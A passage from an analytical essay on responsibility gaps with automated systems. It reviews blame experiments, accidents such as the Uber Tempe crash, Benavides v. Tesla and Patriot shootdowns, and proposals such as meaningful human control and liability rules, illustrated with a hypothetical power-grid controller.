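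The size of the difference varies too. When both drivers made mistakes, the human's rating was about 17 points higher than the machine's in Awad and Levine's first study, which had 786 online participants. The gap was 11 points in a study that used realistic news reports, and only 2.6 points when a representative sample of 2,000 Americans read such reports. The last figure is the best guide to the American public, but it is too small to predict any particular jury's decision.

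Blame also depends on what people expect humans and machines to be good at. In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (2023), Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues gave 206 British participants six stories about road incidents. Participants blamed an automated driver more than a human one in five of the stories, but blamed the human more in the sixth, which involved a stopped bus. In a second experiment with 200 people, participants tended to blame the human driver more when there were warning signs, such as a bus whose passengers might cross the road, and the automated driver more when the danger was harder to foresee. They apparently expected humans to be better at reading a situation and machines at reacting fast.

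If Zhang and colleagues had used only the bus story, they would have drawn the opposite conclusion about whom people blame. The hospital experiments have this weakness because they test only one kind of error in one kind of workplace. Malle and Scheutz add in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About* that people blame robots more for inaction, so blame may also depend on whether the machine in a story acts or fails to act.

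*Who's to Blame* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found no difference in how participants blamed humans and machines, because they blamed whichever one had broken a norm. This agrees with Awad and Levine's results for crashes in which only one driver made a mistake.

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers ask the question. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which participants read about a mistake made by a two-member team at a bank. They gave a human member 7 to 14 points more responsibility out of 100 if the other member was an AI than if it was a human colleague, even when the story cast the participants as that first human. But they answered by moving a slider between the two members, so anyone who thought an AI can't be responsible for anything had to move it towards the human, even if they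 didn't think the human had behaved any worse. Separate scales, like Carro and Lagnado's, avoid this problem.

### What blame ratings are evidence of

It is often unclear what people mean when they blame a machine. PsyPost's *Held responsible yet mere tools* (2023) reports a study in which participants rated an AI driving assistant as partly responsible but consistently saw it as a tool. Awad and Levine point out that we can blame a forest fire for driving people from their homes without thinking that anyone should be punished. One of the mock jurors gave an AI 20 percent of the fault and explained that "it is up to the deployer to teach it that". People who assign the grid controller a lot of blame might therefore be criticizing its engineers.

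Ratings of people are easier to interpret, and there is some reason to treat them as evidence of who deserves blame. Carro and Lagnado note that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense. If responsibility is a flexible social practice, as Tigard argues, then how people assign it should have some bearing on who is responsible. Many of the ratings also depend on what a person could control or foresee, which fits the two conditions philosophers usually require for responsibility.

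But some ratings depend on details that shouldn't matter. Nobody deserves more blame because a car had a manual mode they had no time to use, or less because a story describes an AI as two parts instead of one. Zhang and colleagues' participants blamed automated drivers more than human ones after a collision but not after a near miss, although the driving was much the same. So if most people blamed the grid operator, that would be weak evidence that the operator deserved it, at least until we knew which details had influenced them.

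*In the loop, out of sync* gives a more modest reason to study common judgement. If rules assign responsibility in ways that seem wrong, people may see them as arbitrary and be less willing to follow them. This is plausible, but participants in the experiments judged who was responsible, not which rules they would accept. Someone who blames the nurse might still support a law that makes the hospital pay.

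Awad and Levine draw nearly the opposite lesson from their results. They expect juries to be too lenient towards carmakers when a human driver also made a mistake, so they suggest that federal safety rules may need to set the standard instead. They note that before the 1960s, American carmakers were largely not liable for injuries to a car's occupants, because people blamed crashes on drivers' mistakes. Carmakers improved their designs only after new laws required cars to protect people in a crash. Few people today would call those laws arbitrary, which suggests that a rule can win acceptance even if it first goes against common judgement.

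## Accidents: whom investigators and courts held responsible

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish thinks the wrong person tends to be blamed for accidents, even though investigators, prosecutors and juries usually know far more about a case than someone reading a short story in an experiment. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the operator of an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame for failures they barely controlled and so protecting the technology.

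One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they shut off pumps that were cooling it. But the control room had no direct gauge of the water level, and the reading they relied on was misleading. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

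Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. At one point the nose was so high that the computer treated the sensor readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. French investigators listed several causes, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Elish accepts that the pilots should have had the time and knowledge to recover, so even this case doesn't show that they were blameless.

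Elish claims that the nearest person gets the blame and that this person had too little control to deserve so much of it. A case supports her claim only if both are true. She is writing about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, although she expects those perceptions to influence liability.

### Patriot crews in Iraq, 2003

The US Army's Patriot system, which shoots down missiles and aircraft, has an automatic mode very like the grid controller's, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, explains both modes. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed two allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

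The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent a signal asking it to identify itself as friendly and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power without warning the aircrew. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, longer than the ten seconds Cummings gives for a Patriot veto, and they fired.

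If the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. Its criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because they were based on missiles used worldwide rather than those Iraq was known to have. The crew also lacked one set of identification codes and could reach headquarters only through a radio relay. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command found no negligence and did not charge or discipline anyone.

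In the British account, the crew launched the missile themselves. The second shootdown is closer to a case of a machine acting because nobody objected. After the Tornado's loss, commanders had Patriot units keep their launchers on standby, so that the automatic mode could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On April 2, interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. Hawley writes that the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare, and the first available launcher fired automatically. The missile then searched for a target and found a US Navy F/A-18.

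Commanders had in effect added an approval step to a system that acts unless stopped, but the director either didn't know or forgot that "ready" now meant "fire". An approval is therefore not always clearer evidence of intent than silence. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives a different version, based on Central Command's summary, in which the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Both versions may describe the same order, since Hawley calls the director's words "tantamount to an order to engage".

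An army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thinks this was hindsight, because the crews had done what the army taught them. Central Command later said no disciplinary action was warranted. The pilot's father, himself a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the crews responsible.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, focused on the Patriot system. Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while allied aircraft made 41,000 flights. Mistaking even one flight in 10,000 for a missile would therefore produce about four false alarms alongside nine real threats. The board found that the system's largely automatic operation was poorly suited to these conditions and called for more operator control. It was also puzzled that nobody had fixed the identification equipment, which had already performed badly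 in many training exercises.

So the Patriot crews met Elish's condition of having little control, but officials mostly did not blame them. This is partly because of what investigators chose to examine. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes an army study that set out to examine how alert Patriot operators were, widened to cover 20 years of the system's development, and ended by warning against blaming operators too much.

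Ding's example of a narrower inquiry is the one into the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's computer correctly showed the plane climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. An engineer at the manufacturer, RCA, had argued years earlier for a display of how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Without one, the crew had to work out the change themselves from readings taken at different times. The 153-page official report mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

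### The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The timeline comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

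| Seconds before impact | Car | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in its lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second, with no alert | Looks up about a second before impact |
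| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the driver braked 0.7 seconds later.

Uber's engineers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was walking across the road. The one-second suppression was meant to keep the car from braking hard for false alarms. If a crash was still avoidable after that second, the car would brake within a set limit. Otherwise it would slow only gradually, even though hard braking could have made the impact less severe.

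This is almost the reverse of giving a person notice and then acting unless she objects in time. The system waited a second for the driver to act without telling her it was waiting, and it would not brake hard if she did nothing. When the alert came, she had a fifth of a second to respond.

Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

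But the driver had a chance to prevent the death. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She told investigators she had been looking at the car's own screen. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But it also called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, a danger that Uber had done too little to control. A camera recorded her throughout, but Uber rarely checked such recordings. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut the number of safety drivers per car from two to one less than five months before the crash. It also reported that the unit testing the cars had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

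The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. The NTSB does not assign legal fault. That fell to prosecutors, who charged only the driver. Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault, and in 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver, first charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation. Uber had settled privately with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

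Elish, writing before the final report and the charges, saw a moral crumple zone forming. The prosecution fits her pattern because only the person nearest the crash faced punishment. But the driver had more control than Elish's definition suggests, and watching a show while responsible for a test car is a serious fault. The greater unfairness is that the managers who removed the second driver and left the recordings unchecked faced no comparable penalty.

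### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph, according to Electrek, and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

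Quimbee's case summary, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, notes that Autopilot had detected the stop sign and the parked car. Autopilot assists a driver who is supposed to be driving all along; it doesn't announce an action and wait for an objection. McGee didn't need a notice to know that he should be watching the road, and he could have braked at any time. Tesla argued that he was solely to blame, partly because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control.

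The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it wasn't designed for. The company's message could be mixed. Elish quotes Elon Musk saying in 2015 that the technology was almost at the point "where you can take your hands off", but also that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, and 33 percent to Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a wrongdoer rather than repay a loss, so Tesla's penalty in the verdict was far larger than McGee's despite its smaller share of the fault.

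Judge Beth Bloom upheld the judgment on February 20, 2026, and Tesla's appeal is pending before the Eleventh Circuit. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. This does not follow, because punitive damages depend on how badly a company behaved, and a company can behave very badly while causing less than half of a harm. The foundation also denies that Tesla behaved that badly. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects that the verdict would require carmakers to install features that are not standard in the industry.

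The case is poor evidence for a moral crumple zone. McGee got most of the blame, but he had plenty of control, and the jury still held the manufacturer liable. Awad and Levine expected juries to be too lenient towards carmakers when a driver had also made a mistake. This jury did blame the driver more, but its award was not lenient.

### When makers pay

Elish describes an older case in which people blamed the manufacturer. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. When a technician typed certain commands quickly, the machine delivered a dose but indicated that it had not, so the technician gave another. Victims filed many lawsuits against the manufacturer, and the New York Times blamed a computer mistake in a headline. Elish suggests two reasons why the technicians escaped blame. They could have learned of the fault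 only from patients who felt pain, and by the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the cause.

The Uber and Tesla cases suggest that the kind of legal proceeding is a third factor. A prosecutor has to prove that a particular defendant committed a crime, which is easier against a driver whose phone was streaming a show than against a company whose failings involved many people. In a civil case, a jury can divide the fault, and plaintiffs have good reason to pursue a company that can afford to pay. Elish's idea therefore fits criminal cases and early news coverage better than claims for compensation.

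But successful lawsuits may give too hopeful a picture. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders with no reason to blame themselves. Elish worries that people who believe an accident was their own fault won't use their legal rights. A driver injured while relying on an automated system might therefore never sue, and the case would not appear in any count of verdicts.

### The school in Minab, 2026

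On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit a girls' school in the town of Minab. Newsweek, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), reported that the strike killed about 120 children. It also reported that Maven, a military AI system made by the software company Palantir to help find and select targets, had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's language model, at the time.

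As far as is known, people approved Maven's targets, so this was in-the-loop control. But approving a target may not have involved much more judgement than not objecting to one. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds on average, but this doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school, since many people may have reviewed targets at once and some targets may have been on file for years.

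The organisations involved have each given a reason to blame someone or something else. Officials quoted in the press blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

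These statements could all be true. The officials' explanation also places some responsibility on the military, because officers decide how far to rely on software and whether to heed warnings. Amodei's statement is the closest to Elish's pattern, since it draws attention to the person nearest the strike, who may have had little chance to notice that the target was a school.

The Pentagon's findings could settle much of this, but it had not released them by November 26. Its investigators began work in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026, for Reuters) reports that members of Congress demanded the results in July.

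The public therefore doesn't know who approved the target, what Maven showed them, how long they had, or whether the warnings reached them. Without those facts, nobody outside the inquiry can tell whether the person who approved the strike was careless or had been given an old picture of the site and no time to check it.

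## Proposals for closing the gap

Uber and the US Army could each have fixed an important fault before anyone died, Uber by checking its recordings of the safety driver and the Army by narrowing its criteria for recognising a missile. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues more broadly that any AI accountability gap comes from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice, not from the technology. That is true of many real accidents, but it can't be true of a rare fault that no reasonable test would have found. Some proposals therefore change the machine, or people's jobs, before anything goes wrong. Others would make somebody answer for the harm even if nobody was at fault, and a few philosophers would leave some gaps open.

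### Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is control good enough to justify holding people responsible for what a system does. Campaigners and diplomats adopted the phrase in debates about autonomous weapons, but it didn't specify what engineers should build. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions to address this. It builds on Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control and treats the machine as part of the process by which people decide and act.

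Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts those reasons depend on. The word "tracking" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that people know something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Their example is a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was tracking the background rather than the animal.

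For the grid controller, tracking would mean roughly this:

- If the line were not about to overload, the controller would not cut the power.
- If the line were about to overload, it would.
- If a cut would endanger someone in the district, the controller would choose another district, unless every alternative was worse.

The fatal cut broke the first rule. The controller can't follow the third at all, because it has no information about patients.

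The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs, runs or uses the system to be able to understand what it can do and how it may affect others. The same person must also understand that others may justifiably blame them for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how an army could fail this test even though everyone means well. The programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that moral decisions belong to the commanders. The commanders accept that these decisions are theirs but overestimate the weapon. In the grid case, the engineers might know the error rate but leave responsibility to the utility, whose managers accept it but wrongly believe that operators catch nearly every mistake.

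A stop button doesn't meet either condition by itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the operator and the displays as part of the system, so an operator with a working gauge, a list of patients and enough time could supply the tracking that the controller lacks. But the gauge, the list and the time are what would make this possible, and the button only carries out the operator's decision. Having a button also doesn't help anyone understand the controller. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a fuel gauge that always reads 10 percent too high, which is good enough for a crew that knows about the error but dangerous for a new crew that doesn't. A new grid operator is in the same position as the new crew if they have never heard that 1 notice in 200 is mistaken.

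Van den Hoven had argued earlier that pilots should check before a flight whether the aircraft will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make such a check possible. A grid operator could similarly test the gauge and the button at the start of each shift. If the equipment doesn't allow this, its designers are partly accountable for what happens.

The two conditions don't specify whose reasons count. The utility wants to avoid regional blackouts, patients want their power left on, and the regulator wants its rules followed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would settle this case by case. They also accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can have meaningful human control over it, because the weapon does what the commander wants. This is hard to reconcile with their demand that a system respond to the relevant moral reasons.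 By the same reasoning, a utility could spare the districts where its most influential customers live and still have meaningful human control over its controller. Somebody would be to blame, but the patients would need a separate rule to protect them.

Measuring tracking is difficult too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say only that people may have to set a reasonable threshold. The controller's record of being right 199 times out of 200 covers only the notices it sent, not any overloads it missed. The average could also hide a fault that makes the controller wrong every time a particular sensor sticks. Tracking also depends on what the controller would do in situations that haven't arisen, and engineers can test only a sample of these.

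Moral reasons are even harder to test for, if Miller is right that a machine can follow only non-moral substitutes for them. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't require the machine to understand morality, and they suggest simplifying its surroundings. A self-driving car that can't cope with cyclists could have its own lane. The utility could give every patient on home oxygen a backup battery, which would probably protect them better than any attempt to make the controller recognise them.

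Meaningful human control makes responsibility gaps rarer but does not remove them. Even a system that meets both conditions will sometimes fail, and a person who understood the system and took every reasonable precaution would not be to blame.

### Assigning the jobs beforehand

Miller would close gaps by redesigning people's roles. An institution can give someone a duty that nobody had before, and once a person takes the job, others can hold them to it. Before a mission, the armed forces would write down what the commander, the analyst and the operator must each do, and what they must achieve together. The analyst must judge each target independently and not rely too much on the machine's choice. The commander connects the analyst's finding to the operator's action. The operator should refuse to fire if firing would be unlawful. Each answers for their own part, and all can share moral responsibility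 for the result.

On a power grid, an on-call engineer might check doubtful readings, and the shift manager would have to suspend automatic cuts whenever notices arrived too fast to check. After an accident, the tester, the manager and the operator could then no longer argue about whose job it was to catch the mistake.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, object to collective solutions in general. Members of a group may have to answer for its wrongs even if they were neither careless nor malicious, and making everyone responsible may mean that nobody is held to account. Miller's scheme partly avoids the second problem because it also gives each person a separate task.

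A more serious worry is that assigning people a duty doesn't give them the power to fulfil it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make this point against the legal scholar Roorda, who had argued that NATO's existing targeting procedures could keep autonomous weapons under sufficient control even with nobody involved at the moment of attack. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon. The list includes:

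- the weapon's range, accuracy and explosive power, and whether civilians may be nearby
- whether it can comply with the laws of war on that particular battlefield
- whether the general's staff could switch it off at once
- whether the enemy could tamper with its software
- how well its operators have trained

A procedure can require a general to assess all of this, but the general may still be unable to.

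Miller anticipates some of this. He wants institutions to design both the roles and the technology so that people can exercise judgement, and he sets a demanding standard for an override. The operator must be able to shut the weapon down or take control of it, and shutting it down must leave the force no worse off than if nobody had activated it. The grid's stop button might fail the last requirement. If the utility has dismissed the staff who used to balance the load by hand, an operator who stops a cut may be left with an overloaded line and nobody to deal with it.

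Whoever gives the operator a duty should also be responsible for providing what the operator needs to carry it out. If the operator must check every notice, somebody with authority over the controller must keep the number of notices low enough to check. Otherwise, the duty only ensures that the operator will be blamed when something goes wrong.

### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Even with good roles and controls, a patient can die when everyone did their job. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, suggest that someone of high rank could sign a "blank check" before any autonomous weapon is used. This person would accept blame and punishment for whatever the machines did, even without any other causal connection to it, and in return would get the prestige of high office. Champagne and Tonkens claim only that someone can agree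 to be responsible if an army uses these weapons, and they don't endorse using them.

They admit that this resembles scapegoating but say that informed consent makes it fair. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke think it is still scapegoating, and add that most owners of self-driving cars get no high office in exchange. If the utility's chief executive signs a blank check and then does nothing wrong, consent might make it fair to penalize the executive, but it doesn't make the executive guilty or give the family a reason to resent them for the death. If the executive did do something wrong, the family can blame them even without a signature.

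Taddeo and Blanchard propose a similar idea, the "moral gambit", in which people who use a machine knowing it may go wrong take responsibility for what follows. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke reply that travellers who know they might be mugged on holiday aren't responsible if it happens. The comparison is weak because travellers risk their own safety, while the utility risks other people's. Even so, people who knowingly put others at risk aren't to blame if taking the risk was justified.

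Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke themselves propose settling responsibility before the machine may act. They argue that a machine has no right to act freely, because it can't recognise other people's rights or bear punishment for violating them. It can only borrow the right from its user, who must then answer for what it does. In the grid case, the user would presumably be the utility. This gives the family a definite answer, and they expect it to push manufacturers towards safer machines, presumably because buyers would demand them. But the proposal faces the same difficulty as the blank check if it means blaming a user who took every care.

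The philosopher Maximilian Kiener (2025) avoids that difficulty by giving up on blame. Kiener argues that taking responsibility can be a "normative power", an ability to create an obligation by declaring it, as people do when they make a promise. The person takes on answerability, a duty to explain the harm to the victims, and perhaps to apologise, see how they are coping and prevent a repetition. People can take on this duty before or after the harm, but only if they had some part in developing or using the system, because an apology from a stranger would mean little to the victims.

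The comparison with promising helps explain why a declaration matters. A friend who has promised to help you move house is more useful than one who might help, and you can complain if the promise is broken. Similarly, an engineer who accepts answerability owes the family an explanation, which the family can demand or waive. The weakness is that nobody has to volunteer. A utility could address this by making answerability a condition of certain jobs, which is less harsh than making someone accept punishment in advance.

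Goetze (2022) argues in *Mind the Gap* that computing professionals already have such duties, whether or not they declare anything. If a child angrily pours hot gravy over a cousin at dinner, people expect the parents to apologise and help clean up. Goetze calls this relationship "moral entanglement", which arises when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and another's begins. Engineers are entangled with a learning system because they choose its data, decide what to reward and judge when its training is finished. They should therefore apologise, explain, make amends and correct the system, even if they aren't to blame.

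This describes well what many decent engineers would feel they had to do. Goetze's account of how strong the duty is seems less convincing. On that account, entanglement is stronger when the connection matters more to a person's identity, so a parent owes more for a child's wrongdoing than a citizen owes for a country's. An engineer who is proud of the grid controller might then owe the family more than a colleague who did the same work but only cared about the salary. A better measure would be how much each contributed and how much each can still do to help.

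Whether any of this is real responsibility depends on what the person has agreed to. An insurance company pays for accidents it didn't cause, and nobody thinks it answers for them. An executive who signs a blank check and then sends money has done little more than the insurer. Kiener and Goetze ask for more than payment. Someone who accepts answerability and then refuses to talk to the family does something wrong and can be blamed for refusing. In the terms used here, their proposals provide accountability for the death rather than moral responsibility for it. The family gets an explanation from someone who owes them one, but still has nobody to blame for the death.

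### Leaving some gaps open

Perhaps the family doesn't always need someone to blame. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era* (2022) notes that blame can help people defend shared values, so losing it may matter in some areas of life and hardly at all in others.

John Danaher defends some responsibility gaps by considering tragic choices, in which every option wrongs somebody. Suppose a line really is overloading, and the only way to relieve it is to cut power to one of two districts, both with patients who depend on electricity. An operator who had to pick one might feel guilty for years, however carefully they chose. Danaher argues that handing such choices to machines can be a relief, and that the resulting gap may be welcome. But somebody still has to tell the controller how to rank the districts, so the choice partly moves from the operator to the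 engineers and managers. That may be an improvement, since they have months to decide and can consult the public. Danaher's argument doesn't apply to the fatal cut, because that was a mistake and not a tragic choice.

Munch, Mainz and Bjerring argue that responsibility gaps can have value even when there is no tragic choice and nobody would feel guilty. It is bad for a person to be responsible for wrongdoing, so there is some reason to prefer an arrangement in which no one is. This is true, but it's a weak reason when lives are at stake. A patient who dies is harmed just as much when no one is responsible, and preventing the next death matters much more than sparing an engineer responsibility for wrongdoing.

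The usual reply to both arguments is that gaps invite carelessness. A true gap can't protect careless people, because if someone was careless, there is someone to blame, but careless people could be mistaken for unlucky ones. If investigators routinely accept that nobody could have known, engineers have less reason to run the difficult test. Even a small rise in the error rate, from 1 mistaken notice in 200 to 1 in 190, would mean the controller sent about 12 more mistaken notices a year. So tolerating gaps is safe only where records are good enough to show who took care.

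A similar dispute concerns whether machines leave larger gaps than people do. *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) responds to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who argues that gaps created by autonomous weapons matter only if they are larger than those human soldiers already leave. It replies that armies mostly combine people with machines, so there is no clean comparison, and that nobody should treat the existing gap as inevitable. Heller's comparison is a reasonable way to choose between two weapons available today, but it gives little reason to stop improving either.

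### Redesigning the grid controller

The utility could apply several of these ideas at once by making four changes, each mainly narrowing one or two of Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's four gaps.

| Change | Before | After | Gap it narrows most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer notices | 40 a shift | 8 a shift | Active responsibility |
| Longer windows | 60 seconds | 5 minutes, if the line can bear it | Culpability |
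| Reasons shown | District, reason and time | Also the sensor readings, an independent gauge, registered patients and the next-best district | Moral accountability |
| A named engineer | None | One engineer who can suspend automatic cuts | Public accountability and active responsibility |

**Fewer notices.** The utility could pay factories to reduce their demand first, so that the controller proposes cutting off homes only eight times a shift. If 1 notice in 200 were still mistaken, there would be about 44 mistaken notices a year instead of 219. This narrows the gap in active responsibility because operators could more easily carry out their duty to check each notice. But a mistaken notice would arrive only once in 25 shifts, and people are bad at watching for rare events. The utility could therefore add one drill per shift, a deliberately mistaken notice that the controller would not act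 on. If operators vetoed 80 percent of mistaken notices and 5 percent of sound ones, about two in three of their vetoes would be right, counting the drills, compared with 7 percent before. The utility could also use the drills to measure how many mistakes operators catch.

Operators could be given fewer notices and more time to judge each one. Eight five-minute notices take up the same 40 minutes of a shift as forty one-minute notices. An operator with a working gauge and five minutes to read it has few excuses for missing an obvious mistake, so it is easier to say who was culpable. But some overloads require action sooner, and in a storm many notices may arrive together. In those cases, the log should record that the operator had no realistic chance to judge, and the managers who chose automatic cuts for such conditions should answer for them.

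If the controller showed its reasons on screen, operators could explain why they let a cut go ahead, and engineers could explain why the controller chose that district. The gauge needs its own sensors, or it may repeat the controller's error. Engineers must also check that the reasons shown are the ones that produced the choice. Showing reasons also helps with public accountability if the regulator can read the log.

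A **named engineer** would approve each new version, receive every report of a veto or a mistaken cut, and accept a duty to answer to the regulator and to anyone harmed. An engineer who understood both the controller and this duty would meet the tracing condition. Without the power to suspend automatic cuts, though, the engineer would be a scapegoat. The public also needs to know who the engineer is.

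*Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, designed for software that uses generative AI, that the utility could use to find what these four changes miss. Analysts compare what the system does with each person's role, look for people who have responsibility without matching control, and write a requirement to correct each mismatch. For example, if an operator must check every notice but two can arrive at once, the requirement might limit the controller to sending one at a time except in an emergency. In a user study, experts gave the resulting documents higher average ratings than those from a standard method on six of seven measures of quality. However, most participants were students, and Mao and colleagues have not tested the method in industrial projects.

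Even after these changes, an unforeseeable fault could mislead both the controller and the independent gauge, and a patient could die with nobody to blame. The named engineer would still have to visit the family, tell them what happened and what the utility is changing, and answer their questions.

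## Laws that assign liability in advance

A named engineer can explain the death to the patient's family but doesn't owe them any money. Lawmakers can settle in advance who, if anyone, is liable, without deciding who deserves blame. They do this mostly through four long-standing legal rules.

| Rule | Who is liable | In the grid case |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Anyone who causes harm by failing to take reasonable care | The engineers' firm, if it skipped a test that would have exposed the fault |
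| Strict product liability | The maker of a defective product, however careful | The same firm, if the controller was less safe than people are entitled to expect |
| Vicarious liability | An employer, for wrongs that its staff commit in their work | The utility, if the operator carelessly ignored the notice |
| Command responsibility | A military commander who knew or should have known of subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them | Nobody, though a manager who knew that operators were ignoring notices would be in a similar position |

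Vicarious liability and command responsibility both require someone else to have done wrong. If the operator made a reasonable decision that turned out badly, the utility isn't vicariously liable. If a weapon kills civilians and no soldier committed a crime, the commander isn't liable under command responsibility, because a weapon isn't a subordinate who can commit a crime. Negligence requires a careless person or firm. Only strict liability can provide compensation in a true responsibility gap.

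### California and the autonomy defence

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule took effect on January 1, 2026, and is now part of the state's Civil Code as *California § 1714.46* (2025).

An analysis for the California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no defendant who had successfully used the excuse that lawmakers were trying to rule out. It cites a failed attempt in Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay 812 Canadian dollars in damages and fees.

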